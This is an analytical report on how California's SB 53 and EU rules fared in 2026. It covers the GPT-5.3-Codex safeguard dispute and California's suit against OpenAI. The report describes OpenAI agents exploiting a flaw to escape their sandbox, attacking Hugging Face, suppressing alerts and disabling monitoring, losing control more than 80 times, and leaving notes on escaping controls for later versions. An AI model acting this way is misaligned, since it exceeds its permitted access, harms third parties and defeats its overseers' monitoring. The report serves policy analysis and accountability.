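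These powers also have limits. A company can challenge a demand in court, which takes time, and legal privilege normally lets it withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. Homewood and colleagues list this privilege as an advantage of hiring a law firm for a compliance review. That choice of reviewer benefits the company, but it could prevent a regulator from seeing the most candid account of what went wrong.

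Regulators may also receive more material than they can read, as METR's investigators did, and may need an insider to tell them which meeting or message to look for. A subpoena can't produce records that were never made, and none of the three state laws clearly requires a developer to record who approved a release and who objected. A regulator who wants to know may have to question the people involved under oath.

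## What happened after publication became a legal duty

On 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, began to require large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they had written. Anthropic had prepared a separate document for the law. OpenAI kept its existing framework and was soon in a dispute about what that framework meant. By early December, no enforcement case under SB 53 was publicly known, although California had sued OpenAI under older laws.

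### Two companies' frameworks before and after

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and could have used its existing, detailed Responsible Scaling Policy to meet its new duty. Instead, just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose. Anthropic said at the time that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and would describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where this went beyond legal requirements or differed from them.

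A fair argument for this is that a company can experiment more freely with a policy if a badly judged promise doesn't expose it to a fine, and Anthropic had revised the Responsible Scaling Policy several times since 2023. But the state can then enforce only the less demanding document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for each. An auditor hired under Illinois's law would presumably examine the compliance framework, and Gallagher expects Anthropic to pass the audit because it designed the framework to be easy to meet.

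SB 53 still limits what Anthropic can say about its voluntary policy, because the law's ban on misleading statements covers any claim about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic can openly depart from the policy or rewrite it, but it can't say it follows the policy while ignoring it.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 removed the promise to pause and added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Outsiders could expect to learn more about Anthropic's risks, but they had fewer firm promises to hold the company to. SB 53 would not have prevented the change even if the policy had been the framework the law requires, because Anthropic would only have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

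OpenAI stated in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, eight months before the law took effect, that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, the company narrowed one of the framework's rules by explaining, in the safety report for a new model, what it had meant by the rule. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI added a framework for identifying when AI agents act against its instructions or goals, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

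Other developers loosened their promises too. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine leading AI companies. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. SB 53 did not stop this loosening, but it probably did not cause it either, since competition is enough to explain it and some of it came before the law.

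### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the duty to follow a framework came five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rated this coding model "High" for cybersecurity, meaning it could remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks.

The Preparedness Framework lists three requirements for a model with this rating. OpenAI must protect the model against theft, have safeguards against misuse before releasing it to outsiders, and have safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. The misalignment safeguards are meant for a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. They matter particularly for a coding model, because the developer's own engineers are likely to use it.

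The Midas Project, Gallagher's organisation, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI's own safety report gave the allegation some support. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating, but conceded on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were meant only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that the safety report had clarified wording that OpenAI considered ambiguous. A spokesperson said the company was confident it complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The spokesperson also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety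 Advisory Group.

The two sides disagree first about what the framework requires. The Midas Project reads it as requiring the safeguards whenever a model receives the rating, regardless of the model's autonomy. The critics seem to have the better argument, because the framework attaches the safeguards to the rating and doesn't mention autonomy as a further condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, publicly said much the same after reading the documents. He added that OpenAI could have updated its plan before the release. That would have been lawful and easy, so the failure to do it looks more like an oversight than a calculated breach.

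On OpenAI's reading, whether the safeguards were required depends on the model's autonomy, which the company cannot measure definitively. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A cautious rule would require the safeguards unless the company could show that the model lacked autonomy, while OpenAI in effect required them only if its tests showed that the model had it. The framework does not make clear which rule applies when the evidence is uncertain.

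SB 53's good-faith exemption covers only statements, not the separate duty to follow the framework. An honest misreading could therefore be a defence to the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its compliance, but a court could still fine the company for failing to follow the framework.

SB 53 does not require a developer to get approval before a release, so nobody could settle any of this beforehand. The attorney general would have to sue afterwards and ask a court to interpret the framework. Nolan called the case a potential first test of the law. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later there is still no public ruling, so other developers don't know whether a company may use a safety report to explain away an inconvenient rule.

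Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies. This also explains why a single disputed clause matters so much. When a company writes and interprets the rule itself, almost all the law does is require the company to follow it.

### Google's updated Deep Think

A week later, the dispute over Google's updated Deep Think was mainly about which model the new version ran on, which Google knew and outsiders did not. Google said it was Gemini 3 Pro, but Gallagher suspects it was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not yet been announced.

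Published test scores make the suspicion more plausible. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 45.1% for the previous version. The previous version is a fairer baseline than Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31.1%, because Deep Think spends more computation on each problem than the ordinary model does. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, so a change of model would explain the jump fairly well.

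If the model was new, SB 53 required Google to publish a report on it a week earlier than it did. If it was the old model, the further safety evaluations that Google later mentioned may well have satisfied its framework, but the company did not publish them with the update. An official with the power to demand documents could have found out which model was running by asking Google, but there is no public evidence that any official did.

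### How the Hugging Face attack became public

California alleges that before July 2026 OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them, called sandboxes. In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their sandbox to the outside and used it to reach the internet. According to the complaint, about 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days.

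| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An automated attacker had breached Hugging Face with more than 17,000 actions | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Another unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 26 August | The agents had also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure | OpenAI, with a separate report by METR and Redwood Research |
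| Early October | Agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI |
| 16 November | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | California's complaint |

OpenAI made most of these disclosures itself and deserves some credit for them, but the first came from the victim and the last from a state investigation. NPR reports that OpenAI also admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This admission supports one of California's central allegations.

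SB 53 seems to have required none of them, and KQED concludes that the law did not oblige OpenAI to report the attack even to the state. But deception by OpenAI's agents could have made the attack reportable. The law excludes a model's deception of its developer only in a test designed to bring out such deception, and OpenAI was testing for hacking. KQED therefore overstates the exclusion when it says that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but any report under SB 53 would be confidential.

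Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI later asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits this description, since the intruders reached five customer datasets. The proposal is a change of position for OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in 2024. As quoted, it would require companies to watch for such incidents and strengthen security, but it does not mention telling the public about them.

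### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. He described it in a press release as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. He sued the company on 16 November.

The suit claims that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards, breaking the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that the company's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares, because future attacks could reach hospitals, power grids or banks.

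The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the section of the Civil Code on abating public nuisances. It does not cite SB 53, and Xinhua, NPR and Associated Press describe no SB 53 claim in their accounts of the filing. This does not quite rule one out, because the state can use the Unfair Competition Law to penalise "unlawful" conduct that breaks another statute. California also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. That would not necessarily breach SB 53, which binds a company only to its published framework, and the framework may differ from the internal policies. The suit is brought under general law and does not depend on any of the duties that SB 53 created.

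Bonta has not publicly explained why he chose the older laws, but two practical reasons can be inferred from the laws themselves. SB 53 provides for fines, while under the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law a court can order a company to change its conduct. SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident also matters less if the state can simply argue that OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

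California's allegations about the subpoena may be the most instructive part of the case for anyone designing a disclosure law. The state says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI provided public material, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" describing selected incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, and has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

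If the state's account is right, even an attorney general with a subpoena got the number of incidents but few of the details. But lawyers often negotiate for months over what a subpoena covers, so OpenAI may have been at an early stage of a normal process. A judge could resolve this more easily than most of the case by comparing what the state requested with what OpenAI handed over.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. This would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Xinhua reports that the state is also asking for restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

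The penalties could be small or very large, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If it counted each misleading communication to a customer, the total could be far higher. California courts used a similar approach in a case over pelvic mesh implants, in which Johnson & Johnson's penalties came to about $302 million.

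The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld such a claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. In 2021 a California judge rejected one against opioid makers because the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' marketing caused improper prescriptions. The state can prove causation more easily against OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face directly. It will find it harder to show a continuing danger to the public at large, and OpenAI can answer that it has since improved its safeguards.

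OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But the objection does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own testing. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the company also describes its work since July as an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem, and says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has tested the state's allegations, which Bonta makes "on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims that a plaintiff has yet to prove.

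### European enforcement so far

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Since then, no fine or result of a request for information has become public. This is weak evidence about whether the EU's rules work, because four months is a short time for a regulator to ask questions, study the answers and reach a decision, and the Commission does not have to announce its requests. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

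Still, the EU's rules fit the Hugging Face attack better than California's do. The code of practice requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks, to the AI Office even if nobody died, normally within five days of learning of them. OpenAI signed the code, so it probably had to report the attack. It could argue that the code did not cover an internal test with an unreleased model, but that argument would be weak because the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the code covers a model's development as well as its release. But a report to the AI Office does not inform the public, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed one.

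Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission can still demand information from Meta under the AI Act, but it has to judge Meta's compliance without the code's detailed commitments.

### What can be attributed to the laws

SB 53 took effect for all the large developers on the same day, which makes its effects hard to isolate. The mine-safety study could compare affected mines with unaffected ones, but no similar group of large American AI developers falls outside SB 53. Comparing states won't help much either, because the New York and Illinois laws will apply to much the same companies. Researchers could compare companies' conduct before and after January 2026, but too much else happened that year to attribute any changes to the law.

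Some effects are nonetheless clear. Anthropic wrote its compliance framework because of SB 53. The law also changed the consequences of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. In 2025 the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise, but in 2026 it could allege a violation punishable by a fine. OpenAI responded publicly that it complied with the law, and such a statement can itself lead to a fine if it is materially false. Developers may also have become more careful in drafting their frameworks and releasing models, but only people inside the companies could see this. None of this shows that the law led any company to make a model safer.

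Most of what the public learned about lost control of AI agents came from sources other than legally required disclosures. Hugging Face reported its own breach, outside researchers found further incidents, and the figure of more than 80 came from OpenAI's answers to investigators. States without a law like SB 53 also put pressure on OpenAI. Pennsylvania has no such law, but its attorney general joined a coalition demanding answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve every record of the breach, including any notes on escaping controls that an agent had left for future versions of itself.

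SB 53 has had a poor first year by the standard its supporters set. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the law is meant to generate evidence about risks and so ease an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt bad rules and governments that wait may leave society exposed. So far, the most important public evidence has come from a victim, a series of voluntary disclosures and an investigation under older laws. The state may have learned more from the confidential summaries and incident reports it receives, which would meet part of the law's aim, but outsiders can't tell.

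The attack itself is a more likely cause of OpenAI's later changes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the company called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was responding with more isolated testing environments, tighter controls on agents and more resources for stopping misbehaviour. Reporters kept finding and publicising further incidents, which made it riskier to say nothing. OpenAI had announced several of these measures by August, before Bonta served his subpoena, so the pressure may have worked even without the investigation.

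OpenAI's plans to sell shares also make its motives for disclosure harder to judge. It had submitted a confidential draft for a share sale in June, and the collapse of Elon Musk's lawsuit had removed an obstacle to the sale, according to ArcaMax. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to disclose incidents, since investors can sue if it hides something important, but it also has a reason to keep bad news out of the headlines. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which mattered more. The company was also under pressure over its restructuring. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) records that a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta in May to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. He therefore had reasons to look closely at the company before any agent escaped.

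Enforcement also depends on political will, and California could easily have decided not to sue. The state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. About half of this was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued one of the two companies anyway, but only after a highly publicised attack. An attorney general would have much less reason to act against such a company over an unpublicised breach of a safety framework.

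A stricter law might have brought the incidents out sooner. In Mission Local, Calvin argues that SB 1047 would have let the state start work on mandatory audits and would have required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. An annual audit could have found weak monitoring before July, but it could also have missed it, especially in the first year. SB 1047's rule on incidents is a stronger argument for his side. It would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if that harm had not yet occurred. The Hugging Face attack fits this description fairly well. The report would have gone to the attorney general, though, so the public might still have heard first from Hugging Face.

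California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of critical safety incidents from January 2027, and the first will be a better test of SB 53. If it covers only a handful of incidents for a year in which one company admitted to more than 80 losses of control, the law's definition of a critical safety incident is probably leaving out most of what the state needs to know. A high count would suggest that companies reported more than the law required.
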